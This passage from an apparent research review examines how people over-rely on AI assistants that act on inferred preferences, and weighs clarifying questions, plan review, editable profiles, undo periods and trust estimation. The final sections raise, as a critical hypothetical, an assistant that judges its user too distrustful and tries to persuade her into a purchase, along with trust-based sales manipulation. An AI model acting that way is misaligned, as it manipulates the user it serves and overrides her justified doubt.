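Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the replies suited people better when the assistant asked questions. It chose between preferences at random when it didn't ask, and asking reduced the share of replies that people wanted to change for reasons of taste from 19% to 11%. But acceptance of faulty replies rose almost as much as acceptance of correct ones. Trust scores did not differ significantly.

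People who answered the assistant's questions were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision it had asked about (60%) than in a part it hadn't (43%). In one example, someone buying a smart lock says they want to install it themselves. The assistant picks one they can install, but it arrives after the installation deadline.

The same could happen with the Lisbon trip. If the assistant asks about layovers and then buys a direct flight for the wrong day, the traveller may see that it followed her answer about layovers and not check the date. This is still better than a hidden guess, because software can compare the date with her request. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems run extra checks on the parts they have asked about. Participants generally didn't find the questions much effort, but they had nothing to lose from a bad choice.

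### Approving a plan

Approving one plan takes less time than approving every step. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of its plans, so they seem to read the plans. But in *Plan-Then-Execute*, an experiment by He and colleagues, participants trusted flawed plans about as readily as good ones.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried making people answer questions about an AI's plans. The 214 participants reviewed the AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, others considered what would happen if an important step changed, and some did both.

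People who identified assumptions over-relied least, and those who considered changes over-relied most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. Identifying assumptions didn't noticeably add to overall mental effort. Participants rated doing both exercises as most helpful.

The adjusted analysis links identifying assumptions with less accurate feedback, the reverse of the raw results, and also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors. Both reversals would make sense if accurate feedback had been scored as inaccurate, in which case the adjusted results would favour the questions about assumptions over no questions.

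Identifying assumptions may work well for inferred preferences, since the Frankfurt ticket depends on an assumption. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test this, because they planted errors in method rather than wrong guesses about preferences.

### Showing and editing the profile

Another option is to let users correct what the assistant has concluded about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a chatbot with a dashboard that displays its guesses about the user's demographics. Participants asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using an ordinary version, one that displayed the guesses and one that let them change the guesses and get a new answer. The researchers measured the accuracy of the guesses, people's acceptance of the dashboard and its effect on trust, but not whether people rejected more of the bad advice.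 Demographic guesses are also easier to correct than guesses about layover preferences, because people know facts such as their own age.

In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three participants saw profiles of how they liked an AI to draw out their ideas. All three broadly recognised themselves and liked being able to adjust the profile with sliders. This is weak evidence that the profiles were accurate, since people also recognised themselves in random mood readings. The participants wanted one profile for all tasks, which would save effort but carry a wrong guess from one task to the next.

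*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes showing users what an assistant has inferred about them and the evidence for it. In its example, an assistant keeps suggesting low-salt recipes because it has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom the user mentioned once. If a traveller saw which bookings had led an assistant to infer that she "accepts long stops", she might remember that her employer had set the budget for them. Showing her this evidence when she is about to buy would help, since few of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had ever opened ChatGPT's list of memories.

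### Undo periods and test choices

Giving users time to undo an action places no burden on them when the assistant is right, but it protects them only if they notice a mistake in time. The trials of questions, plans and profiles above did not measure how often people would notice.

Under Horvitz's rule for when to act, the assistant in the earlier example needed a 0.9 probability of being right before buying a ticket that would gain the traveller 10 if right and lose her 90 if wrong. If she could cancel a wrong ticket for a loss of 5, and always noticed the mistake, the threshold would fall to 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or about 0.33. If she noticed only one wrong ticket in five, the average loss from a wrong ticket would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 90 = 73, and the threshold would be 73 ÷ (73 + 10), or about 0.88. A company that assumed everyone cancelled wrong tickets would therefore let its assistant buy far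 too readily.

The assistant could also learn from a few test choices. For example, it could show the traveller the cheap flight through Frankfurt and the direct one for €40 more, and ask which she would take. Unlike a past booking, her answer would show what she turned down. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, two carefully selected choices worked as well as written instructions.

Test choices could help the user judge how much to rely on the assistant, as well as improve the assistant's guesses. If the assistant predicted some of her choices before she made them, she would learn how often it was right about her. Ten predictions would give only a rough estimate, because an assistant with a true accuracy of 74% would have about a 22% chance of getting at least nine right. Twenty or thirty would give a better estimate, but few people would answer that many questions before booking a flight.

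### When an assistant also guesses its user's trust

An assistant that acts on an inferred preference and also adapts to an estimate of its user's trust depends on two unchecked guesses about her. Suppose the traveller has good reason to doubt the assistant's view of layovers. The assistant might decide that she is too distrustful and try to persuade her to take the Frankfurt ticket.

The assistant could ask her how much she trusts it, as Srinivasan and Thomason asked their participants. In their comparison, rating trust barely changed how people behaved. But rating her trust at every booking would be tedious.

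Probe questions measure what people do, which avoids guessing at their attitudes. If the traveller had ruled out stops of more than two hours, the assistant could propose a four-hour stop and see whether she objected before it bought anything. This would show whether she read its proposals, but not whether she could catch a wrong guess about something she had never mentioned. She might also reasonably resent being tested.

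Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, describe a program that learns from the results of past decisions when to follow the person's opinion and when to follow the AI's. It does not consider the user's state of mind. On data from three earlier studies, its choices would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original decisions. They have not tested it with people making live decisions. Like the formula for estimating trust, it needs to know how past decisions turned out.

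A wrong estimate of a user's trust probably does little harm if it only causes a ten-second pause. It could do more harm if it triggers an explanation, because explanations lowered doctors' accuracy when the AI gave them every time. The trials showed benefits using trust that people reported themselves, so the benefits would probably be smaller if the system had to use the poor estimates available now.

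Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of 100 bookings right and the traveller accepts all 100. If warnings lead her to reject three of the five bad bookings and ten of the good ones, her reliance becomes less appropriate.

A company could also use an estimate of customers' trust to sell more, by giving them reasons to buy whenever they hesitate. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against such manipulation and want companies to tell users when an assistant models their trust. Their own trials included a small deception, because the AI did no extra reasoning while it displayed a "thinking" message.

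An assistant can decide when to interrupt based on the stakes, without estimating the user's trust. It could state its main assumption before every non-refundable purchase, however much the user seemed to trust it. When booking a flight, this would take a few seconds even for users who would have noticed an unwanted layover anyway.
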